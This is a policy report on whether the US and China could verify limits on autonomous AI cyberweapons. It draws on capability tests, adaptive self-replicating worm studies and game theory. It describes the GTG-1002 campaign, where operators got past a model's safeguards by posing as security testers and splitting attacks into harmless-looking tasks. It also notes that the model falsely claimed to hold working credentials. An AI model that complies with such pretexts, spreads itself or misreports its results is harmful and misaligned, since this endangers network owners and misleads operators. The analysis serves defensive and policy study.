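# Verifying arms-control agreements on autonomous AI cyberweapons: inspection, self-interest and the limits of sanctions between states

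## What would be restricted, and where governments stand

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. Governments have applied it to nuclear missiles, chemical weapons and conventional armies in Europe. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have raised the question of whether they could also apply it to software, particularly AI systems that find weaknesses in computer networks and attack them without a person directing each step. Such an agreement would have to settle what it forbids, how each side could check on the other, and what a state could do if it found that the other had cheated.

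No arms-control agreement on autonomous AI cyberweapons exists. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to the United States, their leaders also agreed in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither step limits what either country may build, and over the same months AI systems became much better at breaking into networks.

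### What an autonomous AI cyberweapon is

An autonomous AI cyberweapon is an AI system built or used to break into, disrupt or spread through computer networks without a human approving each step. The definition includes use because most of the systems that could do this are general-purpose models that companies sell for programming, research and office work. The skill that lets a model find flaws to repair also lets it find flaws to exploit.

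Ordinary malware follows fixed instructions. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 was autonomous in one sense, because it copied itself from machine to machine without human direction. But it relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and it could not spread to computers with the patch installed. An AI system that is blocked by a patch can look for another way in. It can read an error message, work out what software is running, write a new attack program and try again. Because its methods can change, defenders who analyze one such intrusion may learn little about the next.

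A human hacker who uses AI as an assistant might ask a model to explain some code or draft a deceptive email, then read the answer and decide what to do, so the work moves at human speed. With an autonomous system, a person sets a goal, and the software chooses the steps and carries them out, perhaps against many targets at once. There is no sharp line between the two, because a person can approve every command, a few important ones, or only the choice of target.

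The developers have their own threshold for the far end of this scale. OpenAI, the US company behind the GPT models, rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

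### What such systems can do now

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures these abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack does no harm. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, was the first to complete a range that imitated a small and weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a path through a company network when nobody has deliberately planted one, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

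Two OpenAI models compromised the test network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 in model usage. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months on the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed its design. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen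 on its ranges before.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with either model. No defenders were watching the network or fighting back, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. A company with an alert security team would presumably do better than Zero Energy did, but these runs do not show how much better. The missing safeguards matter less when assessing what governments could do, because a state that had built its own model would have no reason to leave them on.

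The price also matters for arms control, because an attack that costs $168 in computing time leaves almost nothing to see from outside. Missiles need silos, factories and test flights, which an adversary can look for. Training the model beforehand is easier to spot than the attack itself, because it requires large numbers of specialised chips.

A year earlier, real attackers had already handed much of their work to AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimated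 that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, inside a framework of their own. They told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The framework then split each attack into small technical jobs that each looked harmless alone, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. People chose the targets, and Claude mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote the attack code and, once inside, sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

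In those few minutes, a person approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and the final choice of data to take. The campaign still counts as the use of an autonomous AI cyberweapon as defined above, because people did not approve each individual step. But the group could truthfully have said that humans had authorised every attack.

A ban on specialised attack software would have missed nearly all of what the group used. It relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers use every day, and its own programming went mostly into connecting them to the model. The model was also unreliable, claiming to hold credentials that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A strict comparison with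 Zero Energy is impossible, because the company could see only the use of its own model and a simulated network is not a live target. Still, a state planning in late 2026 would be unwise to assume that the obstacle Anthropic described in 2025 remains.

### Promises that nobody can enforce from above

If two governments agreed to limit autonomous AI cyberweapons, each would need a way to tell whether the other was complying. Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting information about what a state is doing, from verification, which is using that information to judge whether the state is keeping the agreement. For example, photographing missile silos by satellite is monitoring, and concluding from the photographs that a state has more missiles than a treaty allows is verification. Two governments can reach different conclusions from the same photograph. With AI, it is even harder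 to judge compliance from the information collected, because a building full of chips looks much the same whether the chips are training a medical model or a cyberweapon.

Rivals can also take more modest steps, such as confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary, non-binding arrangements that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. They are meant to lower tension and the risk that an accident or a misreading leads to a conflict neither side intended. One example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, which gave each government a quick way to explain itself without taking any missiles out of service.

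A promise between states to limit weapons is harder to enforce than a private contract. If one company breaks a contract with another, a court can order it to pay, and officials can seize its property if it refuses. No institution has the same power over states. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and it has no police. The United Nations Security Council can order economic or military measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. In 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the Court's ruling that it had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua.

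For a powerful state, then, the reasons to keep a promise have to come from somewhere else. It may prefer mutual restraint, where both states keep to the agreed limit, to a contest in which neither does. Or it may fear retaliation by the injured state itself, which could resume the forbidden work, cut trade or strike back. Good monitoring supports both motives, because a state that prefers restraint will want to know that the other is also complying, and a government can retaliate only against cheating it has noticed.

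### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments' only relevant understanding before 2026 came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Donald Trump, talks on AI became part of a broader effort to steady relations. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The current arrangements on AI date from the September meeting.

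Officials prepared those arrangements alongside trade negotiations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before the summit, and the American side proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the September session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

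At the summit, the US and China announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published texts side by side. The texts match closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

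Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. If a self-spreading attack escaped from a laboratory in one country, officials in the other would need those answers within hours.

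Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they do not restrain either country's AI development, alter the balance of AI power between them, or provide any means of verification or enforcement. That seems right, and it need not be a criticism. A warning channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if neither government gave up any systems, but neither could use it to find out whether the other was building an autonomous cyberweapon.

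In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

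The Shenzhen meeting then produced something closer to a limit. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account from a television interview on 20 November. He first said the understanding covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, then described it as a rule against autonomy in "major military actions". The second version is narrower and would leave to machines most of the thousands of small decisions an army makes each day. Bessent did not explain whether breaking into a foreign network counts as a major military action. Even if it does, requiring humans to be involved is a weak limit, since the GTG-1002 operators were involved in their campaign too.

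In the same interview, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were already being used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this competition and the understanding on human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of the dialogue session due in November.

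### The running case

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical agreement as its running case, in which the United States and China go further and make two promises. Each state promises not to build or release AI systems that attack and spread through networks without human authorisation, and to declare every training run above a set threshold of compute. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model, and compute means the computing work used to train or run AI models, together with the chips that do it. A declaration is a state's formal report of its relevant facilities, chips or activities, which others then check. Any act that the agreement forbids is a breach, whether or not anyone detects it, so a state that hid a large training run would be in breach even if the resulting model never attacked anyone. The first promise addresses the danger itself, including the chance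 that a self-spreading attack reaches the country that launched it. The second gives the other side something large enough to look for. Much would depend on the wording, including whether three approvals in a campaign like that of GTG-1002 would count as human authorisation.

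## Deciding whether both states would rather hold back

Inspectors can reassure two governments that already want restraint, but "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," as Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what nuclear arms control can teach AI negotiators. So before the designers of an agreement work out how the United States and China would watch each other in the running case, they need to know how each country would rank the possible outcomes.

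### Four outcomes and three kinds of state

Each state either complies or cheats, so each faces four possible outcomes. Game theorists give every outcome a number, called a payoff, which is higher the more the state likes it. They label the payoffs with four letters:

- T (temptation): the state cheats while the other complies.
- R (reward): both comply, which is mutual restraint.
- P (punishment): neither complies.
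- S (sucker's payoff): the state complies while the other cheats.

The numbers below are invented. Most of what follows depends on the order of the payoffs, and the gaps between them matter only for calculating how much trust a state needs.

| State | T | R | P | S | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Cheats, whatever it expects the other to do |
| Wary | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Complies if it thinks the other at least 50 percent likely to comply |
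| Leader | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Prefers to have no agreement |

The tempted state cheats whatever its partner does, because cheating earns it 5 rather than 3 if the partner complies and 1 rather than 0 if the partner cheats. Two such states end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each, which is known as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Better monitoring alone would only confirm to each that the other was cheating. Changing their behaviour requires changing the payoffs, for example through a penalty or the loss of future cooperation.

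For the wary state, cheating on a partner that complies brings 2 (T), less than the 3 from mutual restraint (R). If it thinks the other will comply with probability p, complying is worth 3p on average, because it gets 3 if the other complies and 0 (S) if the other cheats. Cheating is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, because it gets 2 if the other complies and 1 (P) if both cheat. The two are equal when p is one half. In general, a state whose favourite outcome is mutual restraint should comply when p is at least (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]. Monitoring can therefore change the state's choice, for example by providing evidence that raises its estimate of p from 40 to 60 percent.

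The wary state is in an assurance game, or Stag Hunt. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used this game to explain why states that want the same thing can fail to get it. In the story, which he took from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts will trap a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter would rather have the stag but may chase the rabbit for fear that someone else will.

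Jervis thought states had a harder time than hunters because of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Autonomous cyberweapons fit this description well. A government that trains a model to find flaws in its own power grid has also trained one that can find flaws in its rival's grid, and the rival cannot see which use the government intends.

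Jervis's analysis also suggests that better defenses could help without any inspection. A state that would suffer little from being cheated can wait for clear evidence before responding. If better-defended networks raised the wary state's S from 0 to 0.5, the trust it needed would fall from 50 percent to about 33 percent. Jervis recalls that some American analysts around 1960 wanted the Soviet Union to protect its missiles against attack, because a less frightened opponent would be easier to live with. By the same reasoning, the United States might gain if Chinese hospitals and power companies patched their computers.

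Both sides' fear of an unlimited contest also helps, but only up to a point. If a state would rather be cheated (S) than see the agreement collapse (P), the game becomes Chicken, and whichever side can credibly threaten to walk away can demand concessions.

Unlike the other two states, the leader prefers open competition (4) to mutual restraint (3). It expects to win, or at least to stay ahead, and an agreement would take away that advantage. Even perfect inspection would not change this preference. The other side would have to offer it something else of value, or wait until its lead had shrunk.

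A designer can test this by ranking the outcomes separately for each state and each promise. If either state puts P above R, there is no shared interest for inspectors to protect. If both prefer R to P but at least one puts T highest, the agreement will need a penalty as well as monitoring. If both put R highest, most of the effort should go into reassurance. The ranking should rest on budgets, doctrine and past conduct as well as speeches, and it must include every outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but left out the option of neither building.

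This is a simplified picture of how governments decide. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Governments have more than two options, and a spy agency may rank the outcomes differently from a finance ministry. The four payoffs still help show what people disagree about. Someone who thinks China is tempted and someone who thinks the United States is a leader may both oppose the running case, but different evidence would change each one's mind.

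### What a state could lose from its own weapons

The most familiar reason for restraint is that a self-spreading attack can harm the country that launched it. Russia released the NotPetya worm against Ukraine in 2017, and it spread abroad through the networks of multinational companies that did business there. Fei (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, reports that it hit at least 2,000 organisations in more than 60 countries, including Russia, and did over $10 billion of damage. Earlier that year, the WannaCry worm reached roughly 18,000 internet addresses in China and disrupted two large American hospital systems.

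Neither NotPetya nor WannaCry proves that attackers learn to hold back. Most of NotPetya's damage fell on companies outside Russia, so the Russian government may have thought the attack worthwhile. The United States and Britain blamed WannaCry on North Korea, which has few computers online for a worm to infect. The argument for holding back should matter more to the United States and China, because their economies depend on the kinds of machines their weapons would attack.

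AI could make such weapons harder to aim. A conventional worm uses fixed methods, so its makers can choose to exploit a flaw that is common in the target country and rare at home. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm whose methods are not fixed. It examines each machine it reaches and devises an attack for it, and it runs its language model on the chips of machines it has captured.

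The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines imitating a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness, such as a well-known software flaw or a default password. The worm used an ordinary open-weight model from 2025 (its files are free to download), small enough to run on a single high-end chip. In each of 15 runs, the worm had seven days and no human help. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, and exploited them.

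Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine worked. The others often failed because it wrote faulty code, but its copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attempt succeeded. The experiment does not show how fast the worm would cross the open internet, where many machines lack the easily exploited weaknesses of those in the test. In the main runs, the researchers supplied the model's computing power from a shared pool, which may have sped up the spread. In a separate test of whether the worm could supply its own, it set up a working model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

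For a government considering such a worm, the most worrying result is that it sometimes rewrote its own code after an attack or a copy failed. Guan and colleagues concluded that they could not trust any safeguard on a machine the worm controlled, so they enforced their limits from outside, in the software that ran the virtual machines. A state that released a worm onto the internet would have no such outside control. It could include an instruction to spare its own country's computers, but it could not be sure that every later copy would keep that instruction. It also could not stop the worm by switching off a central server, because the surviving copies share the work among themselves.

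Loss of control is a second reason for restraint, even if a worm never spreads back to the state that released it. A system that chooses its own route could enter networks its government had meant to leave alone, such as a hospital's or one connected to nuclear forces, and the other state might mistake this for a deliberate attack. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that models could break into a machine, install a copy of a model there and have the copy do the same to the next machine. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, copying a Qwen model's files, succeeded in 81 percent. The researchers had set the systems up to spread in both experiments, so neither is evidence that a model would escape on its own initiative.

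The two governments also share an interest in keeping AI cyberweapons from criminals and terrorists. Fei notes that during the May summit in Beijing, Bessent promised a joint protocol to keep the most powerful models away from such groups. Fei also describes a worm that the California security firm Calif built in about a week with AI's help, a job that would once have taken a larger team months. The worm could hijack accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging service, through unanswered calls.

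But two states can agree to deny a weapon to everyone else and still keep it themselves, as the nuclear powers have done. This reason supports limits on releasing dangerous systems more than limits on building them. The running case covers both. A release limit would burden China more than the United States, because Chinese developers, such as Alibaba with its Qwen models, rely more than their American rivals on giving models away.

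### Does the Manhattan Trap apply to cyberweapons?

The best-developed argument that two AI powers would both rather hold back concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to Americans who want a crash programme, like the one that built the atomic bomb, to develop superintelligence before China does. Those Americans assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but argue that it makes the race self-defeating.

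If winning the race would give a state a decisive military advantage, a rival with nuclear weapons has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. If the project succeeds, its owner has a hastily developed system that could defeat every army on Earth, and losing control of it would be fatal. If the owner keeps control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's courts and legislature. A state would have to avoid all three dangers to benefit from winning, so racing while the other side holds back is worth less than mutual restraint.

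Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Under the formula above, a state with these payoffs should comply if it thinks the other is even 11 percent likely to do so. They therefore believe verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect. This conclusion depends heavily on the size of R, which they chose as an illustration.

The argument does not apply straightforwardly to cyberweapons, and Katzke and Futerman do not claim that it does. They suggest that states cover automated cyberwarfare in separate agreements. A state that uses AI to break into foreign networks may reasonably expect to gain. The GTG-1002 group stole data from several organisations in 2025, and no publicly known penalty on its sponsor was nearly as severe as the dangers in the Manhattan Trap. For such espionage, T is probably higher than R.

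In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model when mutual restraint is stable. In their model, the first state to cheat starts a race. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1, so restraint is stable when V × (1 − d) × w is less than 1, where V is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and w is the chance that the first cheater wins.

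If the value of winning (V) is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe (d) is 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has at least about a 74 percent chance of winning. With a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, which may suit cyberweapons better, the threshold falls to 67 percent. If winning is also worth 2, it falls to about 51 percent, and any head start would make cheating tempting. The model also treats losing as no better than catastrophe, but a state can survive losing a contest in cyberspace, which makes cheating more attractive still. On the other hand, the gain from winning may be small, because victims repair their networks and change their passwords.

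Whether both states would rather hold back depends on the weapon. Worms that nobody can recall, and the very large training runs that might lead to superintelligence, share some of the features that make superintelligence a trust problem. Targeted spying has few of those features. The agreement in the running case bans systems that attack and spread without human authorisation, but allows closely supervised espionage. A broader ban would cover activities that both states probably want to continue.

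### The case for refusing an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control entirely. They think China favours limits on AI for two reasons. The first is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would hold American companies to the rules while the Communist Party excused Chinese ones. The second is that it is behind, particularly in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone else down.

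They cite Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its forces while the other signatories knew but lacked the will to act. They argue that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of keeping its arms treaties, while American institutions prevented the United States from cheating in return. They also point to GTG-1002, which used an American company's model for espionage in the same year that China's premier proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

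They think inspection would not help, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and, with its allies, to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, chip designs, and access to cloud computing and trained people. They cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years.

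These are two separate arguments, and they depend on different evidence. The first is that China will cheat and the United States cannot. If so, signing gives the United States S, the worst of the four payoffs, and refusing gives it P. Good verification would weaken this argument, because the United States could withdraw once it caught China cheating. The second argument is that the United States is ahead and should stay there. On this view, it is in the leader's position, where even perfect verification is irrelevant.

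Denying China the inputs for AI also has limits. Dodge and Hochberg concede that current controls leak. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that enforcement should be much stricter. Denial may slow China's largest training runs, but stricter enforcement would do little to stop small attack systems, such as a worm that runs on one chip and uses a model anyone could download in 2025.

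Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which each state tells the other about large training runs in advance and both keep developing. He thinks this could suit both sides if both expect development to continue, neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency scramble to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. He accepts that the leader would have no incentive to take part if a large lead would bring a durable and decisive advantage, though a state that was behind might welcome the warning.

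Daley and Dodge and Hochberg therefore agree about how a confident leader would behave, but differ over whether anyone should be so confident. The Zero Energy tests give some support to each view. OpenAI's newest models beat a network that had defeated their predecessor every time, so being one generation ahead can matter a great deal. Such rapid improvement also suggests that a rival could reach the same point before long.

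Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails, and Bessent insisted in November on keeping the American lead, which suggests that the US government sees itself as the leader. If so, it is more likely to accept the running case's promise to declare large training runs than its promise not to build certain systems at all. The first promise resembles Daley's bargain.

### What a good record of compliance proves

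Supporters of arms control can reply that states usually keep their treaties. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993 that states mostly mean to comply, and that when they fail, the usual causes are vague treaty wording, a lack of money or skill, or events outside their control. On this view, states need clearer rules and technical help more than threats. The Chayeses presented the tendency to comply as a reasonable working assumption because they did not think anyone could measure compliance across all treaties.

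Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but argued that it proved little. They imagined a school-board member who cuts the rehearsal budget, attends some concerts and finds that her district's orchestras make no more mistakes than a rival district's. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras switched to easier music. Similarly, states tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

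Downs and colleagues measure a treaty by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, the American-Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s were shallow. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II, signed in 1979, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The START agreement looks deeper because it cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. But Downs and colleagues note that the Soviet political system was disappearing at the time, so past behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without a treaty.

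Demanding treaties also produced deliberate cheating. Japan repeatedly broke the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, often in secret. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, though the United States relied on a clause that allowed extra weight for defences. The American overrun was a much smaller offence than Japan's, but it is hard to reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's belief that American institutions prevent any cheating.

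Later researchers tried to separate the two effects with statistics. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied an International Monetary Fund rule and asked whether signing changed what governments did or only identified those already inclined to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both, and still reported a substantial effect from signing after matching signatories with similar non-signatories. That is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical view, but it comes from monetary policy, where cheating doesn't threaten a country's safety.

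In the running case, the overall record of treaties matters less than what each government would do without this one. If American and Chinese commanders already refuse to release worms they cannot recall, a ban on releasing them would be shallow. It could still be worth having, because the two states may both want to hold back but doubt each other, and a formal promise with some monitoring could give each side enough confidence to comply. A requirement to give up systems that either military is counting on would be deeper, and high compliance with easier treaties is poor evidence that it would hold.

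### Showing that a preference for restraint is real

Every government has a reason to present itself as wary. If a tempted state can persuade its rival that it will comply, the rival complies, and the tempted state can cheat and get its payoff of 5. Statements of peaceful intent are therefore weak evidence, and a sincere state needs some other way to show that it is sincere.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a harder version of this problem. Because a frightened rival might attack first, they ask how the United States, if it seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, could convince other countries that it would not use that power to threaten their survival. They classify signals of restraint by when they burden the state sending them and whether that burden depends on what the state does later.

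Some costs are the same however the state behaves, such as a large sum spent at the start or a committed stream of payments. Suppose such a cost lowers all four of a tempted state's payoffs by 3, to 2, 0, −2 and −3. Their order stays the same, so the state still cheats. An aggressive state would gladly pay if doing so won its rival's trust. Patell and Guest conclude that such payments are poorly suited to proving restraint when the eventual prize is very large.

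A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise works better. This is called tying hands, and the usual example is a public pledge that would be embarrassing to abandon. Suppose the penalty lowers T, the tempted state's payoff for cheating on a partner that complies, from 5 to 2. The tempted state then has the same payoffs as the wary state and will comply if it trusts the other side enough.

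Embarrassment may be a weak deterrent, since American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to an adversary and gained by it. A money deposit would be a stronger one. The state would hand over assets at the start, recover them by keeping the agreement and lose them by breaking it. Governments have little experience of such arrangements, and somebody would have to hold the deposit and decide when a state had forfeited it.

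These methods may suit cyberweapons better than they suit superintelligence. In Patell and Guest's hardest case, the cheater becomes so powerful that the threat of losing its reputation or a deposit can't deter it. A state that cheated with a cyberweapon would still face a rival with its own hackers, trade and nuclear forces, so a moderate penalty might be enough to deter it.

Deposits and signals can both become less effective over time. A deposit that looks large today may look trivial to a government that AI has made much richer. Leaders also change, and Jervis observed that decision-makers cannot bind their successors, so a signal that was honest one year may need renewing the next.

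The strongest signal a state can send is to give up its ability to cheat, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For AI, that would mean building systems that lack a dangerous skill or reliably refuse to use it. Developers would struggle to remove the skill of attacking networks, because it tends to grow as a model gets better at programming. Nobody yet knows how to make refusals completely reliable, either.

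A weaker version is available now. Developers publish specifications that describe how their models should behave, and Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into them. In the running case, each government could require by law that these specifications forbid models from spreading through networks without human authorisation. If only new legislation could remove the rule, the other side would have some warning of a change, but not of a secret model that a government had trained without the rule.

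## Writing the prohibition so that a breach can be observed

Even a state that sincerely wants restraint needs an agreement worded so that its rival can see it complying. When the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based missile forces in 1972, they limited launchers rather than missiles, because satellites could photograph silos but could not count missiles in warehouses. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* similarly argues that in nuclear monitoring, better sensors led to successful agreements only once people had worked out how to structure agreements around them. The designers of an agreement on AI cyberweapons can likewise forbid what they fear, or something close to it that the other side can see.

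### Silos and fermenters

Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 weapons technologies, from rifles to satellites, and argued that two properties do much to explain which ones states have managed to limit.

The first is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development and deployment, and on how quickly a state could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to catch cheating.

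The second property, integration, is how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use the technology. It affects how much else an inspector would learn. An inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships also sees the other ships under construction, and perhaps how the yard builds them.

Long-range rockets show how much distinguishability can matter. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so Washington wanted to inspect both. Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch sites. American analysts could now tell them apart, and in the negotiations of the 1970s Washington stopped demanding inspections.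 Other scholars attribute this more to better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence analysts stressed differences in the rockets themselves in a 1971 estimate. Integration was also low, since long-range rockets had only a few uses.

Biotechnology is the opposite case. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley notes, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons without any system of verification, and the Soviet Union broke it in ways that other states struggled to detect. An attempt to add verification failed in 2002, partly because of political disputes, including some over export controls. The technology made the politics harder, because inspectors would have needed to look closely at an industry that could not let them do so without risking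 its trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". They put cyberweapons there, along with drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970.

AI cyberweapons probably belong even deeper in it. A model trained to attack networks is a file of numbers, like any other model, and runs on the same chips. Conversion can be almost instant. The GTG-1002 operators turned a commercial programming tool into an attack system by telling it a false story and adding some connecting software. Integration is also high, because the models with the best hacking skills also write software for banks, hospitals and armies.

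### The same flaw, for repair or attack

Project Glasswing, a defensive programme that Anthropic launched in April 2026, illustrates the difficulty. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to search for weaknesses in their own and open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

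An attacker would begin in the same way as these defenders. The model reads the code, looks for places where it might fail and tries to make it fail. It may have to write a working attack to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. An observer might see no difference between attacker and defender until after this work, when a defender tells the maker, who writes a patch, and an attacker keeps the flaw secret.

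Even afterwards, the difference between defence and attack can take a while to appear. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and patching them had become the slow part of the work. During that delay, a defensive programme holds a list of unrepaired weaknesses, which is also what an attacker wants. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some findings, which are digital fingerprints that let the company prove later what it knew without revealing the flaws now. But the hashes cannot prove that nobody used the flaws in the meantime.

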